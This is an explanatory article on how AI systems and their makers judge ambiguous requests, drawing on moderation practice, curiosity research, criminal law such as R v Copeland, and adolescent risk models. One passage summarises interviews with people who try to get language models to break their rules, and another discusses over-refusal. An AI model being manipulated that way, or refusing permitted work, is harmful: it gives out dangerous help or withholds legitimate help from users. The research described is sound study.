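# Telling curiosity from harmful intent in ambiguous requests to AI systems

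## What an assistant sees and what it can do

"Which household chemicals are dangerous to mix?" is an ordinary question to ask an AI assistant, a chat program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that replies to typed questions in everyday language. The same words could come from a ten-year-old who likes volcano experiments, a parent clearing out the cupboard under the sink, a cleaner starting a new job, or a novelist who needs a believable accident. They could also come from someone testing whether the assistant will refuse, or from someone who wants to hurt the person they live with.

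An ambiguous request is one whose wording fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose. Intent inference means estimating the purpose from the wording, the conversation, the user's history and the context. Shopkeepers and teachers do this all the time, but they can see the person's face and hear their voice, and have often known them for years. An assistant has much less information and must serve a huge number of people. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion users, according to *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, an October 2026 post by its maker, OpenAI.

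The chemicals question is easy in one respect, because the honest answer is a warning. Bleach gives off poisonous gas when mixed with ammonia or an acidic cleaner, and this warning is usually on the label. Nearly everyone on the list needs exactly that information. Harder requests tend to follow, when a user asks how much gas forms, how quickly, and in how small a room, though the novelist could want those details too.

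### What there is to judge by

Often the assistant sees only the message, without the sender's name, age or reason for asking. If the sender does give a reason ("I'm doing the bathroom"), the assistant can't check it.

Earlier turns in the conversation help an assistant judge intent. The chemicals question looks like caution after a question about limescale on a shower door. It looks worse after a page of fury about a flatmate, although an angry person may also just want to clean the bathroom. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April post on how the company handles violence, makes the general point that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more concerning. But many chats must be too short to show much of a pattern. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than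 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to company figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

Some assistants also keep a memory of past chats, which gives them a longer record of the user, provided only one person uses the account. On a family laptop with a single login, that record mixes a ten-year-old's questions with a parent's.

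Many people reach a model through another company's product. That company, the operator, writes instructions that the model receives along with the user's message, and these can suggest who is asking. If they say the product trains hospital cleaning staff, the sender is most likely the cleaner. If they describe a homework app for primary schools, the sender is more likely the child. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which its models follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, from developers (its word for operators) and from users. The Model Spec is the company's published account of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) has the model obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or for safe completion, which means giving the useful part of an answer while leaving out what would enable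 harm. An operator's instructions cannot override those exceptions, whatever they suggest about who is asking.

An account may include the user's age or an estimate of it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) describes a teenage version of the product that users enter automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if age prediction, which uses behaviour and account signals, estimates that they are under 18.

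The assistant almost never sees what happens after the user closes the window, including whether the bathroom got clean or someone got hurt.

### Who judges

The model is only the first judge. OpenAI's April post describes three layers, and other companies may arrange things differently.

The model makes its judgment while it writes the reply. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants them to discuss violence with people who ask for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, but without giving detailed operational instructions. The company says the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle.

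Automated detection forms the second layer. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible threat"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden material. These systems analyse behaviour as well as content and can flag a conversation or a whole account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists user reports and outside notices alongside the automated tools, so a case can also begin with a person.

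Third, trained human reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it employs them because automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules, or refer it for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. The company reserves this investigation for a limited subset of cases, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

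For the chemicals question, the model should normally give the warning without any system flagging the chat or any employee reading it.

When a conversation is flagged, the reviewer has a longer record and more time than the model, but the model can ask the user what the information is for. OpenAI does not describe reviewers asking users questions during a review; users can give their side on appeal, after the company has acted. It is also hard to tell how well the arrangement works, because the April post is the company's own account and gives no figures for how many conversations the systems flag, how many of those the reviewers dismiss, or how often either is wrong. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027.

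People outside the company sometimes watch conversations too. Schools run monitoring software on pupils' devices, and police in Florida arrested a pupil after such software picked up a question to ChatGPT.

### The range of responses

An assistant and the company behind it have many options besides answering or refusing. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it would mean for the chemicals question | Who acts |
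|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Name the dangerous pairs, explain the chemistry, take follow-up questions as they come | Model |
| Bounded answer (safe completion) | Name the pairs and what to do after an accident; leave out how to produce more gas or trap it | Model |
| Safer reframing | Turn to the likely need, such as how to clean a bathroom or store products safely | Model |
| Clarifying question | Ask what the user is cleaning, or writing | Model |
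| Refusal | Decline, perhaps with the number of a poison helpline | Model |
| Account review | Read the conversation and what surrounds it | Reviewers |
| Ban | Close the account and try to stop the user opening another | Company |
| Notice to a parent | Tell the parent of a teenage user that something is wrong | Company |
| Referral | Report the user to the police on the company's own initiative | Company |

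The order is approximate. A clarifying question takes an honest user a few seconds to answer, and some people would prefer one to an answer with parts left out. A notice to a parent may come with or without a ban. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them in rare cases of possible acute distress, sharing only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told them about bans for violence, as Mariella Moon reported for Engadget in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

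New measures short of a ban keep appearing. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user of any age appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats.

The biggest jump in the table comes between refusal and account review. The steps down to refusal affect the answer, and the user can see them happen and respond by rephrasing, explaining, or reading the label on the bottle. From account review onwards, the company is making a decision about the user, who can't see it begin. The company can reverse a ban on appeal, but it can't take back a name it has given to the police.

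Referrals are rare relative to the number of users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety* for The Next Web, reported that OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every six million of its 1.2 billion users. The figure counts the company's decisions, so it doesn't measure how many users were dangerous, or how many of those referred were. OpenAI's test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which it applies flexibly because someone planning violence may never state the target, the means and the time in a chat.

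A company can also set limits that don't depend on judging intent. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and would not reconstruct how an attacker chose and got weapons. These limits, in words that Constantin quotes, apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. With such a rule, the model doesn't have to guess at intent and risk being wrong, but a historian with a good reason for asking also gets less detail.

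### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is treating a harmless user as dangerous, and a false negative is treating a dangerous user as harmless. Refusing the cleaner is a false positive that wastes a minute. Reporting the novelist to the police is also a false positive, but it could upend the novelist's life. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that deserved an answer, is the everyday kind of false positive. Examples of false negatives are a model explaining to a would-be poisoner how to fill a room with gas, and a reviewer dismissing that person's account as low risk.

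If a company becomes quicker to suspect harm without gaining new information, it will make fewer false negatives but more false positives. Becoming slower to suspect has the opposite effect. How much suspicion should trigger each response depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the base rate, the share of people sending a given request who mean harm.

Misjudging the person doesn't always matter. If ChatGPT tells the poisoner that bleach and ammonia make a toxic gas, it only repeats the warning on the label. A bounded answer gives the parent everything useful and the poisoner very little, so the model can send it without knowing which of them is asking. Inferring intent matters most where no such answer exists, and at the severe end of the table, where the company has to make a decision about a particular person.

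### Why research on teenagers comes into it

One of the six senders wanted to see what the assistant would do. Researchers have studied this kind of boundary testing most closely in adolescents, so their work is the natural place to learn what it means and how often it leads to anything worse.

Many teenagers also use AI systems. The newest US figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Its *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) is based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had still used a chatbot or an AI companion, including 36% of the nine-year-olds, so the ten-year-old with the volcano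 is a realistic user.

NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a higher figure from the JED Foundation, a mental health group, which found that 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. Common Sense found 65% for the same ages. Common Sense asked about free time, so it may have missed children who use chatbots only for school, which could explain part of the gap.

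*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in autumn 2025, found that 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. The last category presumably includes joking and testing the chatbot's limits, but it also covers many other uses, and the published figures don't separate them.

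This research is limited because most chatbot users are adults. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots and 24% used them daily. Teenagers are more likely to use them, but the country has roughly twelve adults for every person aged 13 to 17, so about nine in ten American users aged 13 and over are adults. About three in ten of the teenagers in the autumn survey used chatbots daily, compared with 34% of people aged 30 to 49 in Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

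A finding about teenagers also doesn't show which users are teenagers. Even if a study proved that fifteen-year-olds often ask alarming questions just to get a reaction, a model given seven words about household chemicals still could not determine whether a fifteen-year-old had typed them or, if so, whether that teenager was joking.

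## Curiosity, boundary testing and harmful intent

People often explain an alarming question by saying they were just curious. That can be true without revealing what they intended to do with the answer, which is what a worried listener most needs to know. Curiosity, boundary testing, joking and planning harm are different things, but one person can be doing several of them in the same message.

### Wanting to know

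Psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) roughly defines it as a drive for information, much like the drive for food or water. The paper also describes a common narrower view, in which curiosity has to come from within, so looking something up for an immediate practical advantage doesn't count. By that standard, the cleaner who asks about bleach before a first shift isn't curious, because the cleaner needs the answer for work. Kidd and Hayden point out that an observer often can't tell whether someone is acting out of curiosity. A child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may simply like risk.

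In the 1950s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne sorted curiosity along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which draws animals and people towards new sights and sounds and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which is a desire for knowledge. The second runs from specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, to diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation of the kind that boredom produces. A ten-year-old who watches a model volcano erupt and wants to know why has specific, epistemic curiosity. Someone typing grim questions out of boredom has diversive curiosity, and their next question may well be about an unrelated subject.

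The most influential account of why curiosity feels urgent is the information-gap theory of the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) treats curiosity as a form of deprivation that sets in when people notice a gap in what they know. A small amount of information increases curiosity, much as a little food increases hunger, and enough information brings satisfaction or, quite often, disappointment. Kidd and Hayden cite a trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues that fits the theory. People were most curious when they had an inkling of the answer, and least curious when they had no idea or felt sure of it. Some were willing to pay for answers they could have had for free after the session.

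The theory matters for the harder follow-ups to the chemicals question, about how much gas forms and how quickly. Someone who has just learned that bleach and ammonia make a poisonous gas knows enough to notice what they don't know, so if Loewenstein is right, the warning itself may prompt the next question. Increasingly specific questions can look like planning, but ordinary curiosity would produce them too. The finding is about trivia, which is a rather different subject, so it is only a reason to be cautious about treating the pattern as a sign of planning.

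*The psychology of morbid curiosity* (Scrivner, 2021) defines morbid curiosity as a motivation to seek out information about dangerous phenomena. *Choosing the negative*, an earlier psychology paper, uses the term for curiosity about death, violence or harm, and explicitly excludes the idea that it is unhealthy. Scrivner's 24-item questionnaire covers four areas: the minds of dangerous people, violence between people, damage to the body, and paranormal danger. One item is about being curious what the world's deadliest toxin would do to the body, which would be an ambiguous request if someone typed it to an AI system.

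Many people have this interest. Scrivner gave 137 adults 32 choices between something morbid and a tamer alternative, such as an interview with an FBI profiler or one with an astronaut. They chose the morbid option 14.7 times on average, a little under half. Questionnaire scores accounted for just over half of the variation in how often people chose it, so the questionnaire does seem to measure something that affects behaviour.

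The link between morbid curiosity and a dangerous character is less clear. Among 329 adults, those who scored higher on morbid curiosity tended to be more rebellious (a correlation of 0.55) and more fearless (0.50). More worryingly, they also tended to be more Machiavellian, or willing to manipulate others (0.49). But they tended to score slightly lower on coldheartedness (−0.12), so the typical morbidly curious person is not especially callous. Scrivner didn't measure whether anyone had harmed or planned to harm another person. Younger participants scored higher on morbid curiosity, but all were adults, so it's unclear whether the trend extends to fifteen-year-olds.

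Exploratory curiosity means wanting to know something, or to see what happens, with no plan to use the answer against anyone. Berlyne's and Loewenstein's psychological accounts of curiosity don't include that last condition, so a poisoner who finds toxicology fascinating could count as curious under either account.

### Testing, provoking and joking

A boundary-testing request is one that a user sends partly to find out whether and at what point the assistant will refuse, or to see how it will react. A user interested in the reaction wants to see whether the assistant lectures, offers a helpline number, plays along, or perhaps threatens to tell someone.

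Someone who is provoking wants to annoy or shock somebody, such as a parent reading over their shoulder, the company, or whoever sees the screenshot. Someone who is joking doesn't mean the request literally, hopes somebody will get the joke, and may not care about the reply. These aims can easily overlap. A boy who asks how to poison his brother while the brother sits next to him can be joking with his brother and testing the assistant at the same time.

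One way to tell these senders apart is to consider what would satisfy them. A refusal satisfies someone testing a rule, because it shows where the rule is. The joker wants a laugh, and the provoker wants someone to be upset. The would-be poisoner is satisfied only by an answer that works. The curious person also wants a real answer, so this method is better at distinguishing the poisoner from the rule-tester than from the curious ten-year-old.

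For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had been trying to get language models to break their own rules. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Most participants were doing it for fun, and one asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many mentioned curiosity, and one described getting stuck for an hour or two on something they hadn't really meant to try. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems in the open. Some had professional reasons, and many enjoyed the attention their posts attracted.

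Some participants made a game of getting a model to do a specific thing, such as suggest crimes, provide a drug recipe or explain how to raise the dead. Presumably these players had no use for the recipe itself. One participant had challenged friends and family to play.

All of the participants said they had no wish to do harm, but Inie and colleagues concede that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers first recruited those most active in public discussions of getting round the models' limits, then asked them to suggest others, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone quietly probing a chatbot for a harmful purpose. It was also mostly male and drew heavily on technical jobs. The interviews establish that some people send shocking requests out of fun or curiosity, but not what share of such requests are sent for those reasons. A far broader range of people also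 use chatbots now than in the winter of 2022.

### Planning to do something

People want to do many things they never intend to do, such as punching their boss. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that an intention is more than a strong desire because it involves commitment to a plan. Once people have decided to do something, they start working out how, rule out options that would get in the way, and usually don't reconsider the decision without a reason. Plans are usually partial at first, and people fill in the details as they go. A person who has decided to visit a friend in Leeds may not yet know which train to catch.

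A user has harmful intent, in the sense used here, when they have a settled aim of causing harm and the answer would serve that aim. A user who writes a page of rage about a flatmate may have no settled aim. If a user is planning to hurt the flatmate but asks how to remove limescale from a shower door, the request doesn't meet the definition because the answer wouldn't help them cause harm.

Bratman also used two imaginary bomber pilots to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. One drops bombs to kill civilians and break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will kill children in the school next door. Both expect the children to die. But if the school evacuated its pupils, the first pilot would have to look for other victims, while the second could still bomb the factory.

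Criminal law makes a similar but finer distinction. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, separates four grades of fault. People act with purpose if they aim for the harmful result, with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow, and with recklessness if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Negligence, the lowest grade, covers people who should have noticed the risk and didn't. English law uses the same basic ideas but draws the lines a little differently.

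Suppose someone mixes bleach and ammonia in a shared flat. If they do it to gas their flatmate, they act with purpose. If they do it to get rid of mice, practically certain that the gas will also injure the flatmate asleep in the next room, they act with knowledge. If they just want to see what happens, aware that someone else might breathe in the gas, they are reckless. The flatmate could end up in hospital in all three cases, but only the first involves harmful intent.

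### From fantasy to attempt

A person can be thinking about harm without being anywhere near doing it. The table uses the same flat to separate four stages.

| Stage | How far the person has got | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | Imagines the harm without considering doing it | Writes a revenge scene in which the flatmate chokes |
| Ideation | Considers doing it but hasn't decided | Wonders whether they could go through with it |
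| Preparation | Has decided, and gathers means or information | Buys the products and finds out when the flatmate will be in |
| Attempt | Starts to carry it out | Begins mixing them outside the flatmate's door |

In Bratman's terms, intention begins between ideation and preparation. People don't necessarily progress through the stages in the table, though. A person can stay at fantasy for life, drop back from preparation, or act on impulse and skip most of the stages.

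Criminal law usually applies only at a late stage. England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", although Parliament has made some kinds of preparation crimes in themselves, including preparation for terrorism. An ambiguous request can fit any of the first three stages, which differ mostly in what the person is thinking.

Even a full trial, which gives jurors far more to go on than a few lines of text, may not settle which stage someone had reached. Garden Court Chambers' *No further retrial for teenager accused of planning terrorist act* (2014) describes the case of a Loughborough teenager whom one of the chambers' barristers defended. Prosecutors said he had drawn up detailed plans and stockpiled weapons and explosives for what he called a "New Columbine". The defence described him as isolated, unhappy and autistic. The jury couldn't reach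 a verdict, and there was no further retrial.

### Motive and plan in the same person

Curiosity is a motive for wanting an answer, while intent is what the person plans to do, so knowing one doesn't establish the other. The ten-year-old is curious and plans nothing. The cleaner may be neither curious nor planning any harm. A poisoner might ask only for what the plan requires, or might also have been curious about chemistry since school.

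In October 2025 a jury at the Old Bailey in London convicted a 33-year-old man of four offences of making or possessing explosives and cleared him of two more, as Pennink (2025) reported in *Self-styled nerd guilty of making explosives in shed*. He told police that he was trying to collect every element in the periodic table and was "just a nerdy kid who likes doing science". Police also found racist messages, including one about driving an armed tank into a mosque. He was not charged with planning an attack, and the verdicts don't show that he was planning one. Someone who had seen only the element collection would have formed a very different idea of him from someone who had seen only the messages.

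The novelist from the chemicals example also has a plan, to write a convincing scene. On the narrow view this isn't curiosity, because the novelist wants the information for a practical purpose. The plan gives some idea of how much detail would help. A convincing scene needs the smell, the coughing and the fumbling with a window catch, but not quantities that would work. If the questions go well beyond the scene, the book no longer explains them, though curiosity still might, since research exposes new gaps in what the novelist knows. An answer can also be harmful when the plan is harmless, because a novelist who prints a working method gives it to every reader of the book, which could be reckless.

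A teenager may make an appalling request only to see whether the assistant will comply, with no plan to use the reply. On the exploration account, much adolescent risk taking is a normal way of gaining experience, so this kind of testing is not strange. School threat assessors make a related distinction between transient threats, which carry no lasting intent to harm, and substantive ones, which show such intent or may hide it. A test can still have consequences, because if the assistant complies, the teenager has the information, and so does anyone who receives a screenshot. Some tests may also hide a sincere question. A teenager frightened by their own violent thoughts might well try a flippant version first, to find out whether it is safe to ask.

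### Dangerous without malice: *R v Copeland*

The hardest people to classify are those who mean no harm but may cause it anyway. Curiosity can make people careless, at least with themselves. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes an experiment from Hsee and Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* in which researchers left students alone with a pile of pens, half of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Of the 54 students, half knew which pens were rigged and half knew only that some were. The students who didn't know which were rigged clicked more pens and got more shocks, though they had nothing to gain except finding out.

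Someone's curiosity can also harm other people. Inie and colleagues recount that Robert Tappan Morris wrote the self-spreading program that brought down the early internet in 1988 "simply to see if it could be done".

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Copeland* (2020) deals with this kind of person. In April 2018 police searched the terraced house in Coventry where Chez Copeland lived with his mother. They found about ten grams or less of HMTD, a sensitive high explosive, in his bedroom and in the garden shed he used as a laboratory. Copeland had no convictions, and doctors had diagnosed him with autism as a child. He said he had an obsessive interest in the military, had become interested in bomb disposal after seeing the film *The Hurt Locker*, and wanted to understand how explosives worked. Six or seven times before, he had made other explosives, set them off or tried to in the back garden,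 and filmed the results.

Prosecutors charged him under the Explosive Substances Act 1883, which allows a sentence of up to life imprisonment. They also brought six counts of possessing information likely to be useful for terrorism. The 1883 Act deals with the difficulty of proving a guilty mind in an unusual way. The prosecution must first prove circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the person does not have the explosive for a "lawful object". If it does, the accused must show that there probably was a lawful object, and showing the absence of a criminal one isn't enough.

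Copeland's lawyers said he wanted to experiment and educate himself. The trial judge ruled this out as a defence before any jury could hear it, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Both relied on *R v Riding* (2009), in which a man claimed to have built a pipe bomb out of curiosity about whether he could. The appeal judges reasoned that curiosity might explain why Copeland had gathered the explosives, but it didn't identify what he was going to do with them.

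The Supreme Court disagreed by three to two. Lord Sales, with Lord Reed and Lord Carnwath agreeing, held that experiment and self-education are objects in the ordinary sense of the word, as self-defence is, and are not unlawful in themselves. Private experimenters had a long history, and Parliament had made allowance for them in an Act of 1875. He held that *Riding* was correct on its own facts, because the defendant could have found out whether he could build a pipe bomb by filling the pipe with sand instead of explosive. An accused person also did not have to specify exactly how he would use the explosive. Lord Sales gave the example of a chemistry teacher, who could rely on education as an object without a precise plan for using the substance.

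The majority said that the experimenter's object would no longer be wholly lawful if he knew that he would injure other people or damage their property, or was reckless about that risk.

Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Hamblen dissented. They thought an object had to include both what a person wants to do and why. "Private education" left out what Copeland would do with the explosives, and "personal experimentation" left out why he would do it. Without more detail, nobody could assess whether the use would be lawful, and explosions in a back garden carried an obvious risk of injury, damage and public nuisance.

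The judges in effect disagreed over whether Copeland had only a motive, curiosity, or also a plan. Bratman's account gives the majority some support, since a person can intend to experiment before working out the details. But the dissenters' complaint applies to many ambiguous requests, because "I'm curious" explains why someone is asking but not what they will do next. A court can examine that through witnesses and cross-examination, while an assistant can only ask and decide whether to accept the answer.

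The Supreme Court decided only that Copeland could put his defence to a jury. He never needed to, because prosecutors offered no evidence on the explosives and terrorism-information charges, according to Dearden in *Experimenting with explosives can be legal, Supreme Court rules*. Copeland admitted owning a stun gun and acquiring an explosive without a certificate, and went free because he had already served the time.

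Seven months after the judgment, two other men tried to use the same defence, and the Court of Appeal read it narrowly in *R v Flint & Anor* (2020). Anthony Holmes said he had made explosives out of "morbid curiosity". One neighbour had logged nine bangs in ten days, and Holmes had broken two windows and a paving slab. He had also sent messages about planting a bomb under a woman's car, which he called dark humour. The judges didn't have to decide whether he was joking, because the nuisance and the damage were enough to defeat the defence. Simon Flint had filmed himself blowing up an apple and a cucumber. He had set off at least one device inside a lock-up where he kept other explosives, and the judges found him at least reckless. They added that the defence doesn't cover any experiment with explosives that creates a risk of harm to other people or their property. That seems stricter than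 Lord Sales's wording, and would probably rule out experiments in most back gardens in terraced streets.

If Copeland had asked an assistant about explosives and told it the truth, his request would have met the definition of exploratory curiosity, but his neighbours would still have had good reason to want the assistant to refuse.

### Is "curious or malicious" a false pair?

Curiosity and harmful intent are arguably a false dichotomy. Curiosity is a reason for wanting to know something, while intent concerns what a person means to do, so a person can have both. Many people have neither, such as a cleaner with a practical question or a boy showing off to his brother. The dichotomy also leaves out recklessness, and it treats a state of mind as fixed, when someone may start a conversation idly and be in a different mood an hour later.

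A company that accepts all of that still needs a practical way to separate curiosity, boundary testing and harmful intent, because the model has to send some reply and a reviewer has to close or escalate each case. The courts also had to reach decisions about Copeland, Holmes and Flint. They accepted that curiosity could be real and looked at what each man was doing with his explosives and who might get hurt.

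The dividing line can differ from one decision to another. A limited answer about a poisonous gas is appropriate for both a careless experimenter and a poisoner, because the same instructions could injure the same neighbours. A referral to the police needs a finer distinction, because they will need to know which kind of person they are looking for. A careless experimenter may be an urgent danger to the people next door but has not chosen a victim. When prosecutors dropped the main charges against Copeland in March 2020, he had been in custody since May 2018, according to *Autistic man from Coventry cleared of terrorist charges*, a statement by his solicitors, Hodge Jones & Allen.

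## The dual-systems model of adolescent risk taking and its critics

Some of the people who send alarming questions to AI systems are teenagers who want to see what happens. Psychologists disagree about why teenagers do this. According to the best-known explanation, the dual-systems model, adolescents take risks because their reward seeking rises before their self-control has matured. Researchers still use the model widely, although several of the most direct tests have not supported it.

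### How the model works

The psychologist Laurence Steinberg set out the model in *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-taking* (2008). He proposed that people take more risks as teenagers than as children or adults because two brain systems develop on different timetables.

The brain's dopamine system changes dramatically around puberty. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that helps the brain anticipate and pursue rewards, and Steinberg thought the change made teenagers keener on rewards, especially around friends. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, place this reward system mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low behind the forehead.

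The control system helps people plan ahead and resist impulses. It relies on the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex and on regions further back in the brain, and it improves gradually through adolescence and into the twenties.

The model predicts that risk taking will peak during the few years when the reward system is highly reactive and the control system is still developing. Later, rewards become somewhat less tempting, control gets stronger, and people take fewer risks. Some writers compare adolescence to starting a car's engine before its brakes work well.

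Imagine a 16-year-old on a garage roof who is thinking of jumping into the neighbours' pool. According to the dual-systems model, he may understand that he could miss, but the jump tempts him more than it would have at 10 or would at 26. At 26 he would also be better at talking himself out of it.

### Three versions of the curves

The neuroscientist B.J. Casey and her colleagues published a similar theory, the maturational imbalance model, in the same year as Steinberg's paper. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, explain how its predictions differ from Steinberg's. Beatriz Luna and Catherine Wright later proposed a "driven" version, which Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) describe in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*.

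| Version | Reward seeking | Self-control | Early adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual systems (Steinberg) | Rises, peaks in mid-adolescence, then falls | Rises gradually into the twenties | Self-control is stronger |
| Maturational imbalance (Casey) | Rises steeply in early adolescence, then levels off | Rises gradually until it catches up | The two are about equal |
| Driven dual systems (Luna and Wright) | Rises above the adult level, then falls back | Reaches the adult level by mid-adolescence | Self-control has changed little since 16; reward seeking has dropped |

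In all three versions, reward seeking outstrips self-control in mid-adolescence, but they differ on why risk taking later declines. In Steinberg's version, the boy on the roof will feel less tempted and also gain more self-control. In Casey's, he will stay just as keen on thrills, but his self-control will catch up. In the driven version, he already has an adult's self-control, but the temptation is unusually strong and will fade. Whether a sixteen-year-old has adult self-control seems to depend partly on how calm he is.

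The versions also differ in that Steinberg supposes the two systems develop separately, while Casey supposes they influence each other. Casey's later work, including *Beyond Simple Models of Self-control to Circuit-based Accounts of Adolescent Behavior*, gives more attention to how experience shapes the brain circuits involved. A group led by Monique Ernst added a third system, for avoiding harm.

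### Thrill seeking in eleven countries

Most early tests of the model took place in the United States and western Europe, where many adults expect teenagers to be a bit wild. If the predicted pattern appeared only there, culture might explain it better than brain development.

In *Around the world, adolescence is a time of heightened sensation seeking*, Steinberg, Icenogle and colleagues (2017) tested 5,105 people aged 10 to 30 in Sweden, Italy, Cyprus, Jordan, Kenya, India, Thailand, China, the Philippines, Colombia and the United States. Each person spent about two hours on questionnaires and computer tasks. The researchers measured sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences, with six true-or-false statements, a card-gambling task and a driving game. They measured self-regulation with six statements about planning and about acting without thinking, and with two tasks.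 In one, people had to name the colour of the ink when, say, the word "blue" appeared in yellow. In the other, a puzzle, the researchers timed how long people paused before their first move.

Across the whole sample, sensation seeking rose through adolescence, peaked at 19 and fell during the twenties. Self-regulation rose until 24 and didn't change significantly after 25. These results fit Steinberg's curves fairly well, although the peak at 19 is later than the middle of adolescence.

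The pattern was less consistent within individual countries. Sensation seeking rose and then fell in seven of the eleven. It kept rising with age in Jordan, and Steinberg and colleagues found no age pattern in Sweden, Colombia or Cyprus. Self-regulation increased with age in nine countries, but not clearly in Jordan or India. They could not readily explain the exceptions.

The rise and fall was also small compared with the differences between people of the same age. On the sensation-seeking questionnaire, which ran from 0 to 100, the average score was 56 at ages 10 to 11, 62 at 18 to 21, and 56 again at 26 to 30. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was about 28.

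It's also unclear how well the three tests of each trait measured the same thing. The correlations between the sensation-seeking tests ranged from 0.03 to 0.07, so people who reported loving thrills on the questionnaire were barely more likely than others to drive recklessly in the game. The correlations between the self-regulation tests were no stronger. Steinberg and colleagues had expected weak correlations, which are common between questionnaires and tasks, and considered the combined scores a useful summary.

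The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it couldn't show how anyone changed. It also didn't test whether sensation seeking and self-regulation predicted what people did outside the laboratory. Steinberg and colleagues point out that rates of risky behaviour vary considerably around the world. They take this as good news because it means biology doesn't make recklessness inevitable.

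*Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* (2025) used nine years of brain scans, cognitive tests and behavioural data from NCANDA, a long-running US study of young people and alcohol. Adolescents whose emotional and reward system outpaced their control system had a higher risk of starting to drink heavily. Heavy drinking was also associated with weaker control later, so alcohol may cause some of the mismatch in older drinkers.

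This is some of the best recent evidence for the model because the researchers followed the same people over time and studied a risk that can seriously hurt them. They also used many more measures than earlier studies and inferred how the systems developed from patterns in the data. That method can find things a short questionnaire would miss, but it can also fit the quirks of one sample, so the result needs to be replicated with other young people and other kinds of risk.

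### Too vague to fail?

In 2012 the psychologists Jennifer Pfeifer and Nicholas Allen published an influential critique of the model, arguing that too few studies connected brain development with what teenagers actually did. They also pointed out that brain development is more complicated than the model's two curves suggest, and that strong activity in the reward system sometimes goes with healthy behaviour and strong activity in the control system with unhealthy behaviour.

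Later critics made the related complaint that the model's predictions were too vague to test. Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the gap*, ask what strong evidence against a role for imbalance would look like. They note that some researchers have treated a preference for small, immediate rewards as a sign of weak control, and others as a sign of a strong reward system. If researchers can choose which system a test measures, they can make many different results fit the model.

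Strang and colleagues defended the model in a reply to Pfeifer and Allen. They agreed that few studies had linked brain activity to real-world risk taking, but blamed this on the small size of brain-scanning studies. Even when activity in a brain region has a substantial correlation of 0.5 with some behaviour, researchers need about 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at a strict statistical threshold. Most developmental studies at the time had fewer than 40 in each age group. They argued that the model had rarely been tested against real-world behaviour, but that this did not make it inaccurate.

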